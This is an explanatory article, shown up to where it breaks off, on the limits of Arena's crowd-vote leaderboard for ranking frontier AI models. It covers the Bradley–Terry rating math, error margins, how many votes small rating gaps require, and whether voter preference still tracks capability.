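# Limits of crowd voting for ranking AI models more capable than the voters

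## How pairwise votes become a model rating

Crowd voting ranks AI models by asking ordinary users which of two answers they prefer. The largest crowd-voting platform is Arena, a public website that opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena, and took its current name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them. Arena uses millions of these votes to compute a single number for each model, then publishes the ranking. This works if voters can tell the better answer from the worse one. It is an open question whether they still can once the strongest models all answer everyday prompts acceptably and differ mainly in ways most people cannot check. The answer depends partly on how votes are turned into ratings.

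Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, as a side project of two doctoral students, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and a professor, Ion Stoica, according to Zhang's company profile, *LMArena*. The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), criticizes the usual fixed question sets because they miss open-ended use, they leak into training data as they age, and many complex tasks have no agreed right answer to score against. A website where visitors keep typing new questions does not become outdated in that way. The team also approached experts to grade answers, but Stoica recalled that nearly all of them said they had no time, according to ZDNet Korea's account of a paper by the Manchester researcher Sam Hind.

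The side project is now a large business. It raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). By the end of June, Angelopoulos counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. Those totals cover the whole site, including images and video. The text leaderboard alone was based on 9,241,799 votes over 427 models on 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). Laboratories advertise their rankings. When Demis Hassabis of Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, for example, he announced that it ranked first on the leaderboard, according to ZDNet Korea. Laboratories also enter unreleased models under codenames and use the votes to help decide which version to release. Arena had run more than 300 of these pre-release tests by April 2025. It has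 also sold evaluations as a service since September 2025, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks.

### One vote

Suppose a user asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The answer on the left takes three lines. It starts with the product of any finite list of primes, plus 1. Dividing this number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. The answer on the right fills a page, with headings and a friendly introduction, but its proof is wrong. The proof relies on the claim that the product of the first few primes, plus 1, is always a new prime, and it checks this only for 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime. The next number in the series, 30,031, is 59 × 509.

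The user then votes for one of the two models. Chiang and colleagues also let undecided users choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they could pick a winner. They set no grading rubric because they saw no way to hold so many different people to one standard. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site shows the models' names after the vote and draws a new pair for the next prompt. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Votes in the separate mode where users choose the two models do not count either, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

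Arena throws some votes away before it computes anything. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the rules as they changed. Since July 2025 the company has discarded surplus copies of the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and conversations in which the user tried to get a model to reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. In September 2025 it began to drop users whose voting patterns look statistically arbitrary. In May 2026 it widened the intake: it had been turning one in ten ordinary single-model chats into a blind comparison, and it now counts those votes as well. They came with two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier part of the chat, and Arena estimates and subtracts both. (It makes a similar correction, style control, for features such as length and formatting.)

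At no point does anyone check whether the better proof won.

### The formula

What survives of the vote is a line in a table: model A met model B, and A won. To get from such lines to a ranking Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons from 1952. Each AI model receives one number, its rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends on the two ratings only through their difference:

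P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The win rate below is the share of votes, excluding ties, that the higher-rated model is expected to win. Equal ratings give a win rate of 50%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. The 400 and the 10 are Elo-style conventions, as used in chess ratings. Both appear in a copy of the early leaderboard code on Hugging Face, along with a starting rating of 1,000.

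| Rating gap (points) | Expected win rate | Wins and losses in 1,000 decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 507 to 493 |
| 26 | 53.7% | 537 to 463 |
| 105 | 64.7% | 647 to 353 |
| 186 | 74.5% | 745 to 255 |

The odds that A beats B are 10 raised to the power of their rating gap divided by 400. Because rating gaps add, the odds multiply. If A beats B two times out of three (odds of two to one, a gap of about 120 points) and B beats C equally often, the formula implies that A beats C at four to one, or 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared A and C. Arena needs this inference because its 427 text models make almost 91,000 possible pairs, and some of the older models left the site before the newer ones existed.

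Rating models this way relies on a strong assumption that one number per model is enough. A model that wins on code and loses on poetry gets a single rating somewhere in between, which depends on how many people asked for code. And if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of ratings can reproduce the pattern. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the statistics remain valid when the assumption fails, provided the error margins are computed in a suitably robust way. The ratings are then the best single-number summary of the votes, not a measure of each model's true strength.

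A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −(h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)) over all votes, where h is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability that the formula gives to a win for A. Each vote pulls on the two ratings in proportion to h − p, the actual result minus the predicted probability. If A had a 75% chance and won, the pull on its rating is 0.25 upwards; if it lost, the pull is 0.75 downwards. Upsets therefore move ratings more than expected results do. In the example above, a vote for the page-long wrong proof pulls up the rating of the model that wrote it and pulls down the rating of the model that wrote the correct proof, exactly as a vote cast for better reasons would.

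Arena gives less weight to votes on pairs that meet often, so that popular matchups do not dominate the fit. It also fits all votes at once, whereas early versions of the leaderboard updated ratings one vote at a time, as chess federations do with games. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that ratings updated this way never converge to the true values, while those from a joint fit do if true values exist.

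### Why only differences count

Adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so the votes don't determine the zero point and someone has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set one model's coefficient to zero and measure the others relative to it. To convert their coefficients to the familiar Elo scale, one multiplies them by about 174 and adds any chosen constant. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* works through this conversion for competition climbers.

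Each fit sets its own zero, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing on its own, a model at 1,500 is not 7% better than one at 1,400, and ratings from separate fits are not comparable. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points in the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that computes LMArena's leaderboards, while the leader on the website in November 2026 had about 1,527. Putting that difference of about 400 points into the formula would predict that the newer model wins ten times out of eleven, but the prediction would be meaningless because the two ratings come from different fits.

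### Ties and error margins

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses. Ties are a notable share of the votes, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticizes the model for leaving them out. The usual fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a set of 128,287 human comparisons. With h = 0.5 in the expression above, a tie pulls the two ratings towards each other.

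Counting ties makes the models look slightly closer, as a comparison with the tie-free version of the table on Arena's website shows. The leading model has 4,273 votes in the default table and 3,309 in the one without ties, so about 23% of its votes were ties. Removing them increases its lead over a Google model near the bottom of the top ten from 29 points to 36, but this raises its expected win rate against that model only from 54.2% to 55.2%. The comparisons that Arena now inserts into ordinary chats add no ties, because Arena discards those where the user skips the choice.

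Every rating also comes with a confidence interval, a range showing how far the rating might be off because of chance in which users and prompts turned up. The sample code in LMArena's package uses 95% intervals. This means that if the whole collection of votes were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited number of votes would give. Until July 2025, Arena calculated the intervals by recomputing the ratings on many random resamples of the votes. It now uses a direct formula, which gave nearly the same widths when Arena compared the two methods. More votes make the interval narrower, but each additional vote makes less difference. On the November table, a model with 4,273 votes had a margin of ±10 points, and one with 84,375 votes had a margin of ±3.

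Overlapping intervals make a plain ranking misleading, so Arena now prints a "rank spread", the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst, beside each position. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its interval. Grok 4, third in the sample output, has an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies wholly above that, so Grok 4 could be second. But seven of the nine other models in the printed top ten have intervals that reach above 1,078, so it could be eighth. Arena treats models as tied when their rank spreads overlap.

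A rating's confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If most voters prefer page-long proofs, another hundred thousand votes will narrow the interval, but models that write such proofs will still be rated higher.

### Capability, quality and preference

Capability, quality difference and preference are easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do on tasks with a checkable result, whether or not any voter notices. A quality difference is a difference between two answers in correctness, completeness or usefulness that a fully informed judge would recognise. It is large between the two proofs, since only one of them proves the theorem. Preference is which answer the voter picks, and this is what Arena records. A voter who remembers a little number theory will pick the short proof. A voter who doesn't sees three dense lines next to an easy-to-follow explanation with five correct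 worked examples, and may well pick the explanation.

The quality of a single answer can also differ from the model's overall capability. The model that got this proof wrong might prove the theorem correctly nine times in ten. On an easier prompt, both answers would have been fine, so comparing them would not have shown which model is better at mathematics. A preference that differs from an expert's is also not always a mistake, because for a poem or a holiday plan there may be no fact about which answer is better beyond what the user likes.

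Chiang and colleagues tested how often voters on their own platform agreed with experts. They had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students judged blind, spending three to five minutes on each pair and checking facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pairing and 90% on the other, and their disagreements were mostly on prompts without a right answer. Chiang and colleagues attributed the rest of the disagreement between voters and experts mainly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes and 87% to 89% of the experts', so the crowd ranked the two models correctly but understated the margin. In both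 pairings, though, one model was much stronger, and agreement on such pairs is weak evidence about pairs in which both answers look right.

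## How close the top ratings are, and what a small gap means

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was thirtieth with 1,482, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site that reprints the board every week with its error margins. At these ratings, the leader should win 53.7% of decisive votes against the tenth model and 56.4% against the thirtieth, compared with 50% between equally rated models.

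Within the top ten, the differences are smaller still. Gemini 4 Argon, in second place, is 7 points behind the leader, which gives the leader an expected win rate of 51.0% against it. That gap is smaller than the leader's margin of ±10. Anthropic models hold places five to ten, and only 5 points separate the first of them from the last. Their intervals all overlap one another, so the votes are not a good reason to list them in that order rather than another.

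GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September as its flagship, is not among the top fifteen. A Meta model is fifteenth with 1,493. Astra does a little better on software prompts alone, which make up about a third of the text votes and where Arena ranks it fifteenth. Its score of 1,527 there is 22 points behind the leader and 2 behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which costs about a cent for a typical task against Astra's 24 cents. This is odd given Astra's test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, had it tied for first place in September.

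### A February model level with a September one

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and both have 1,503 points in IT之家's November table. (Arena's own page has Fable 5.1 one point lower.) Both models have enough votes for a precise comparison. Opus 4.6 has 84,188 votes and a margin of ±3 points, and Fable 5.1 has 22,408 votes and a margin of ±5. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the ratings is zero give or take 6 points, so voters prefer Fable 5.1 between 49% and 51% of the time. Arena puts the median cost of a task at $0.07 for Opus 4.6 and $0.46 for Fable 5.1.

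The older model had also kept its place for a long time. In September, shortly before Gemini 4 Argon joined the leaderboard, Arena rated Opus 4.6 at 1,505, one point below the top score.

Models from these generations score very differently on tests with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 and Astra both score 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so Astra can stand in for Fable 5.1 where only Astra has a published score. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Opus 4.6 has 155.6, and Astra has 167 in Epoch's September assessment. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on that index, so the gap of about 11 points is most of a year's progress.

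The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March, the best frontier model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for Astra in September.

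Differences in how the models are set up make these scores harder to compare. The same model can run at different effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. Arena tests Opus 4.6 at "High" and Fable 5.1 at "Max". The surrounding software also matters. ARC Prize also reports 99.9% for Astra at a lower effort setting, with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Some of the gap between 0.50% and 62.7% may therefore come from the set-up.

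But effort can't explain the tie on Arena, since Fable 5.1 had the higher setting. Effort also seems to have little effect on votes. On Arena's board, the High setting adds 7 points to both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. At that setting, Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points, Opus 4.7 has 1,501 and Opus 5.5 has 1,507, so several rounds of new releases gained Anthropic 4 points. Opus 5, which Arena added in July at both High and Max, is not in the top fifteen at either setting, although its ARC-AGI-3 score was sixty times that of Opus 4.6.

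A defender of the leaderboard could fairly reply that hardly anyone comes to Arena to have a model explore an unfamiliar game. The heading of Arena's text board is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 may be equally good at that. If so, the tie is correct, but it doesn't show which model can do more. Laboratories that advertise first place on the text board as evidence that they have the world's most capable model are misreading the ranking.

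The other possibility is that Fable 5.1 gives better answers to the prompts people type, but voters don't notice. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

### The same week on the web-development board

Arena runs a separate board for web development, where users compare websites or small applications that two models have built from the same description. In the same November week, according to IT之家, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,824 points, the tenth model had 1,743 and the thirtieth had 1,638. The leader should therefore win 61.5% of decisive votes against the tenth and 74.5% against the thirtieth. Astra, which does not appear near the top of the text board, was seventh with 1,764, down from second in the week of 5–11 October, according to IT之家 (2026).

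The first and thirtieth models are 186 points apart on the web-development board and 45 points apart on the text board. Part of this difference comes from the number of models on each board. The text board ranks 427 models, so the thirtieth is in the top 7%. The web-development board had only 90 models in June (Arena, 2026), so the thirtieth was only just in the top third, and one would expect it to be further behind the leader.

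Comparing the same models on both boards removes this problem. Four models in the November tables can be set against Gemini 4 Carbon in this way:

| Gemini 4 Carbon against | Gap on text (win rate) | Gap on web development (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 39 points (55.6%) | 110 points (65.3%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 43 points (56.2%) | 99 points (63.9%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 45 points (56.4%) | 86 points (62.1%) |
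| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 14 points (52.0%) | 4 points (50.6%) |

Three of the four gaps are two to three times as wide on the web development board. The exception is Carbon's sibling Neon, which is close to Carbon on both boards. Four pairs are a small sample, and all of them involve the same leader, but they suggest that the contrast between the boards is not just a result of how many models each one lists.

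Voters on the web-development board have an advantage because they can click through the applications they are judging. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the platform shows users the applications even when they contain errors, so a broken menu counts against the model that produced it. Models may also differ more at building websites than at answering questions, and the table is consistent with both explanations.

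The web-development board also appears to show a clear gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1. On 19 June its top score was Fable 5's 1,654, so Opus 4.6 was no higher than that. (A tracker, CodeSOTA's *AI Code Arena*, had Opus 4.6 leading what appears to be this board at 1,548 in March.) In October Fable 5.1 had 1,744. The June and October ratings come from separate fits, so comparing them requires a model that was on the board both times. GLM-5.2 was, and it went from 1,593 to 1,603, which suggests that the scale had shifted by about 10 points. Allowing for that, Fable 5.1 was at least 80 points ahead of Opus 4.6, for a win rate of 61% or more. This is a rough estimate because it relies on one reference model.

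### Whether the gap has narrowed

If voters have been losing the ability to separate the best models, the ratings at the top of the text board should have moved closer together over the years, and they have. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between first and tenth place fell from 11.9% of the rating to 5.4% within about a year, ending in early 2025. The same calculation for November 2026 gives 1.7%. A percentage of a rating is a poor measure because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and Arena has changed its method several times since early 2025. Still, no plausible change of zero or method would make a stable gap appear to shrink this much.

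More recent movements are too small to show much. First and tenth were 31 points apart on the text board in the second week of October and 26 points apart six weeks later. On the web-development board, the gap fell from 139 to 81 points over the same period, even though the leader's rating rose, because several new models had arrived just below the top and a stronger model now held tenth place. Earlier, at the end of 2025, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) had first and ninth 121 points apart. These changes in the web-development gap reflect release schedules more than voters.

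Progress at the top is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how many models are ranked below. In the November fit for text, Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model that month, is 24 points ahead of Opus 4.6, a leading model from February. At that gap, users comparing the two prefer the newer model 53.4% of the time. On web development, the top score rose from 1,512 at the end of December 2025 to 1,654 in June and 1,824 in November. These scores come from separate fits, so the 312-point rise is approximate, but taken at face value it gives the November leader a win rate of 86% against the December one.

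Over most of a year, AI companies probably made their models meaningfully better at other tasks too, not only at building websites. Either text prompts give the newer models too little opportunity to show those gains, or voters don't notice the gains when the models show them.

### How many votes a small gap takes

Whether a gap as small as 26 points can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), by an independent researcher, calculates how many are needed. It treats the comparison of two models as a series of coin tosses, in which one model wins each decisive vote with probability p. The distance from an even contest is δ = p − ½, so a win rate of 54% gives a δ of 0.04.

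With n votes between two equal models, the share of wins scatters around 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. By the usual 5% standard, an observer may declare a winner if the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations away from 50%. A model whose true lead is exactly that large will still fall short in about half of all experiments, through bad luck. To succeed in nine experiments out of ten, it needs a further 1.28 standard deviations. The true lead δ must therefore be about 3.24 × 0.5/√n, and solving this for n gives

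n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Because δ is squared, half the gap takes four times the votes.

| Comparison, November 2026 | Gap (points) | Win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development, 1st and 30th | 186 | 74.5% | 44 |
| Web development, 1st and 10th | 81 | 61.5% | 200 |
| Text, 1st and 30th | 45 | 56.4% | 630 |
| Text, 1st and 10th | 26 | 53.7% | 1,900 |
| Text, 1st and 2nd | 7 | 51.0% | 26,000 |
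| Any two models 5 points apart | 5 | 50.7% | 51,000 |

Lee leaves out ties, so this is a best case. If 23% of votes are ties, as they were for the leading text model, getting the 51,000 decisive votes in the last row takes about 66,000 votes in total.

The table also assumes that voters compare the two models directly. On Arena, each model is mostly compared with others, and the rating fit connects the results. This takes more votes, because each model's rating adds its own uncertainty to the gap. As a rough guide, two models that are never compared directly would each need about 100,000 decisive votes before a 5-point gap was visible. No model in the top ten has that many. Gemini 4 Argon, which Carbon had already overtaken by 22 November, collected about 22,000 votes in the six weeks to that date and would need half a year at that pace to reach 100,000.

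Arena has enough votes to show that the first model is ahead of the tenth, but too few to show whether it is ahead of the second. While a model is still current, the platform can barely detect gaps of 5 points or less, if at all, and these include all the gaps between fifth place and tenth.

Lee then checked how often comparisons on Arena are this close, using the 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes in data from a 2023 paper on the platform. Six pairs (17.6%) were near-ties, which Lee defines as a δ of at most 0.10. The median near-tie had a δ of 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect. Across all 34 pairs, the median δ was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which takes 26 votes. To check the formula, Lee drew random subsamples of different sizes from the real votes and counted how often a test detected the difference.

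The 17.6% figure comes from pairs collected when models differed far more than the leaders do now. A δ of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. On the November text board, the top thirty models fit within 45 points, so by Lee's definition every pair among them is a near-tie.

Lee proves that choosing prompts more cleverly can't reduce the number of votes needed when the difference between two models is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, as it mostly was in the Arena data. Concentrating votes on a few kinds of prompt helps only if those kinds account for most of the difference. Lee also argues that MT-Bench, a curated set with fixed tasks, produces wider margins than Arena's open prompts, but the evidence is mixed. Although results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, the median δ in Lee's figures is smaller there (0.285 against 0.321), and the near-ties are closer.

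Lee also found that 41% of pairs were near-ties on BigCodeArena, a platform where voters can run the code that models write. That is more than twice the share in chat. Being able to run the product therefore does not guarantee a wide gap, because the models also have to differ.

When gaps are small, removing a few votes can also change the leader. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that removing just 2 of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to put a different model in first place. They searched for the most damaging votes rather than picking at random, and the result dates from the GPT-4 generation, when the board held far fewer votes. The present leader, Carbon, is less exposed. By the rating formula, erasing its 7-point lead would require deleting roughly 70 of its winning votes, which is still a tiny share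 of the board's 9.2 million votes.

### Why ratings bunch together

Some of the compression at the top comes from how Arena collects and processes votes. For example, if half of all voters clicked at random, a model that would win 60% of careful votes would win only 55% overall, and a 70-point gap would shrink to 35. The random clicks would not change the order of the models, but detecting that order would take four times as many votes. Counting ties as half-wins also shrinks the gaps, though by less.

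The correction for style can also narrow gaps. If 10 of a leading model's points come from longer and better formatted answers, Arena subtracts those points and the model moves closer to its rivals. This narrowing is deliberate and arguably an improvement. The correction can equally widen a gap when the better model gives plainer answers.

The top ratings also look closer together when each company has several entries. Anthropic holds eight of the first fifteen places on Arena's text board, Google four and Meta three. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each appear twice, with and without extra effort, and two settings of one model are likely to get similar ratings. If we keep only each company's best entry, Google has 1,527 points, Meta 1,512, Anthropic 1,507, and the fourth company 1,493 or below. That is a spread of at least 34 points over four companies, compared with 26 over ten models.

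None of this explains why the same pairs of models are two to three times further apart on web development than on text. Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3, for example, are 110 points apart on web development and 39 on text, and the presence of several versions of Claude or many other entrants cannot shrink the gap between those two. Random votes could shrink it, but only if text voters were much more careless than web-development voters. Nearly two thirds of the text votes would have to be random to produce the whole difference.

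The remaining explanations concern the answers themselves. The leading models may be about equally good at answering people's text prompts, or one answer may be better in a way the voter misses. In either case, a cleaner voting process would not change the ratings.

### What more votes can and cannot fix

Lee's main warning is that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. This warning is right for most close pairs on the leaderboard. The 7-point gap between Carbon and Argon may be a real lead or due to chance, and another 50,000 votes would help settle which.

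Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, by contrast, already have enough votes to show that their ratings are within about 6 points of each other. Ten times as many votes would narrow that to about 2 points. If the ratings still agreed, Arena could be very confident that its voters have no preference between the two models, but it would be no closer to knowing whether one of them is right more often.

Suppose fully informed judges would prefer model A's answers 55% of the time, but ordinary voters, who like the layout of model B's answers, choose A only 48% of the time. After 1,000 votes, the result is 48%, give or take 3 percentage points, and a cautious reader would call it a draw. After a million votes, the margin of error shrinks to 0.1 points and B's lead is statistically clear, so the leaderboard ranks B first even though A gives better answers.

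A formula in Lee's appendix shows that a tiny correlation between votes is enough to set such a limit. If something pushes voters in the same direction, so that any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then no number of votes gives more information than 1/ρ independent ones. With a ρ of 0.001, even a million votes give no more information than 1,000 independent votes. Detecting a 5-point rating gap takes 51,000 independent votes, so a correlation of just 0.00002 would make the gap undetectable with any number of votes. Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt, but that test cannot detect a taste that voters share on every prompt, because such a taste shifts the average instead of making votes on the same prompt more alike than votes on different prompts.

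The printed margins of error don't account for this or for other kinds of movement in the ratings. In October Astra had 1,786 points on the web-development board, with a margin of ±11. Six weeks later, IT之家 listed it at 1,764, which is 22 points lower. The model's name and setting were the same, but the models it was compared with and the votes on it had changed.

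## The argument that votes stop tracking capability

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same rating on Arena's text board, and both have so many votes that chance is no longer a good explanation. Critics of crowd voting have an explanation that would cover any two strong models:

1. Most of the prompts people type are saturated for the leading models, meaning that all of them answer acceptably.
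2. On the other prompts one answer is better, but voters often can't tell which.
3. A voter who detects no quality difference picks the answer with the more appealing style.
4. The ranking at the top therefore need not follow capability.

The conclusion is limited to "need not" because the most capable model may also write the most appealing answers, which would make the ranking correct by luck. The first three steps are factual claims, and researchers have put forward parts of them. Huang and colleagues changed the leader by deleting two votes, but had to delete 63 after removing the models in second to fifth place. One explanation they suggest is that the top models are so closely matched that voters struggle to tell them apart on the prompts Arena receives. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful but do little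 to ensure that they are correct.

### Goedecke's version

Sean Goedecke makes most of this argument in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, a blog essay written soon after Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The only part missing is the claim that most prompts are saturated. Goedecke once thought blind voting was the best possible way to find the strongest model. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models did poorly on the leaderboard, even though he says they were widely considered the best for most of 2024.

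Goedecke's main explanation is that people can't judge the content of answers beyond a certain level. Anyone could see that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, was stronger than GPT-3.5, because it solved harder problems and got confused less often. Comparing models at or above GPT-4's level is much harder. He likens this to conversation, where you can see when someone less intelligent than you fails to follow your points, but when someone's remarks confuse you, you can't easily tell whether they are over your head or nonsense.

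For example, Goedecke asked the platform about the policies of Lord Cornwallis, who governed British India from 1786 to 1793. He got two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but placed different emphasis on two points. The answers said Cornwallis wanted a class of Indian landowners to act as middlemen and secure British control of the countryside, and that he wanted to prevent an Indian-born class from gaining direct influence over the British administration. Goedecke did not know which point deserved more weight, so he could not say which answer was better.

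Goedecke may have been right to be undecided. Both points are defensible history, since Cornwallis gave local landholders secure title to their estates and also shut Indians out of senior posts. If the two answers were equally good, the prompt was saturated and his indecision was correct, but if a historian would have preferred one, Goedecke missed a difference in quality. Neither he nor anyone who sees only his vote can tell which was the case.

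Goedecke's other explanation is that voters favour a chatty style, with long answers and emojis. He argues that Meta took advantage of this by entering a "chat-optimized" version of Llama 4, which ranked second. The version Meta released ranked 32nd.

His claim about a threshold is too general, though. Voters on Arena's web-development board compare models far stronger than GPT-4, and they still prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Kimi K3 65% of the time. The capability level at which people can no longer judge models seems to depend on the task and what they can see of the result.

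### The case for the votes

The best published counterargument comes from computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025), in a post that otherwise criticizes companies for gaming the leaderboard. Reiter considers Arena one of the best leaderboards because it is well designed and measures things people care about. He also points out that its questions can change as models improve. If people ask stronger models harder questions, prompts will not stay saturated for long, and the first step of the argument fails.

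Arena's founders also reject the idea that experts should have the last word. ZDNet Korea reports that Angelopoulos believes that the world is turning against experts as final judges of everything and that nobody needs a doctorate to have a valuable opinion. In *Our response*, a 2025 reply to academic critics, Arena maintains that any non-trivial gain in score has to come from substantial improvements to the model.

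The critics claimed that a company could test many versions of a model and publish the one that got lucky. Arena reasonably replies that luck adds an estimated 11 points or so after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that new votes gradually remove this gain. But more votes would not remove an advantage that comes from a taste most voters share. Llama 4's fall of 30 places suggests that a company can gain a lot on Arena by changing how a model talks.

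Both sides agree that the votes measure preference, but they disagree about whether preference is still good evidence of capability. The French government runs a similar platform, and its paper *compar:IA* (2026) says the ranking reflects users' relative preferences, not performance on specific tasks. A much more critical paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions.

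### A model of the vote

A small formula shows how the steps of the argument combine. It is an original illustration, not a published result. Take a stronger and a weaker model, and assume for now that the stronger one never gives the worse answer. Let h be the share of prompts on which its answer is better, and c the chance that the voter detects this. When the voter detects nothing, style decides, and s is the chance that style favours the stronger model. Its win rate is then

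p = hc + (1 − hc)s

Suppose the stronger model gives a better answer on half of all prompts and voters notice this 80% of the time. Out of 100 votes, the stronger model wins 40 because voters notice its answer is better. If style favours neither model, the other 60 votes split evenly, so it wins 70 in total. The table converts this and other cases into rating gaps.

| Situation | h | c | s | Win rate of the stronger model | Rating gap (points) |
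|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent differences, perceptive voters | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 70% | 147 |
| Rare differences, perceptive voters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 54% | 28 |
| Frequent differences, unperceptive voters | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 54% | 28 |
| Rare differences, style slightly against the stronger model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 49.4% | −4 |
| Rare differences, style in favour of the stronger model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 63.2% | 94 |

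A win rate of 54% can occur when 90% of prompts are saturated and voters judge the rest well, or when half of all prompts reveal a difference and voters miss most of them. The formula depends only on the product hc, which is 0.08 in both cases, so no number of votes can distinguish them. Harder prompts would help in the first case, and better-informed voters in the second. A small margin p − ½ can therefore result from differences that are obvious but rare, although Lee treats the margin as a sign of how easily people perceive a difference.

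When style is neutral (s = 0.5), the stronger model's win rate is 0.5 + hc/2, which is above one half unless voters detect nothing. Saturated prompts and poor judgement shrink this lead but don't reverse it, so the argument depends on its claim about style to show that the models would be ranked in the wrong order, rather than just rated closely.

As hc falls, a smaller stylistic disadvantage is enough to reverse the order. The stronger model loses once s drops below (0.5 − hc)/(1 − hc). When quality decides 40% of votes, that limit is 0.17, so style would have to favour the weaker model five times out of six. When quality decides 8%, the limit is 0.46. A stylistic disadvantage too small to change the order in 2023 could therefore put the weaker model first today, even if voters' tastes have not changed.

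The formula can also be used to estimate the share of votes decided by quality from real win rates. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on the text board, has an expected win rate of 53.7% against the tenth model. Quality decides about 7% of their votes if style is neutral between them, and none if style favours Carbon 53.7% of the time. For Carbon and Kimi K3, the estimate assuming neutral style is 11% on text and 31% on web development. Arena has already corrected its ratings for length and formatting, so s covers only the style effects that correction misses.

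The assumption that the stronger model never gives a worse answer is unrealistic. Two models may be good at different things, so that one gives the better answer to 54% of prompts and the other to 46%. Perfect voters would then also produce a 54% win rate, and the small gap would accurately reflect how closely matched the models are.

Voters can also choose "tie". If everyone who detected no difference did so, the remaining votes would all go to the stronger model and style would not matter. Lee found that ties are more common between closely matched models, so some voters do use the option this way. But only about 23% of the leading text model's votes were ties. If voters detected a difference in just 8% of comparisons, most of those who detected none must have picked a winner anyway.

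### Whether a large crowd corrects its errors

One reply to the critics is that individual mistakes don't matter when millions of people vote. In the January 2026 discussion of *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a commenter called coderenegade argued that users don't need to be experts as long as they are right more than half the time.

This reply draws on the jury theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters are independent and all have the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

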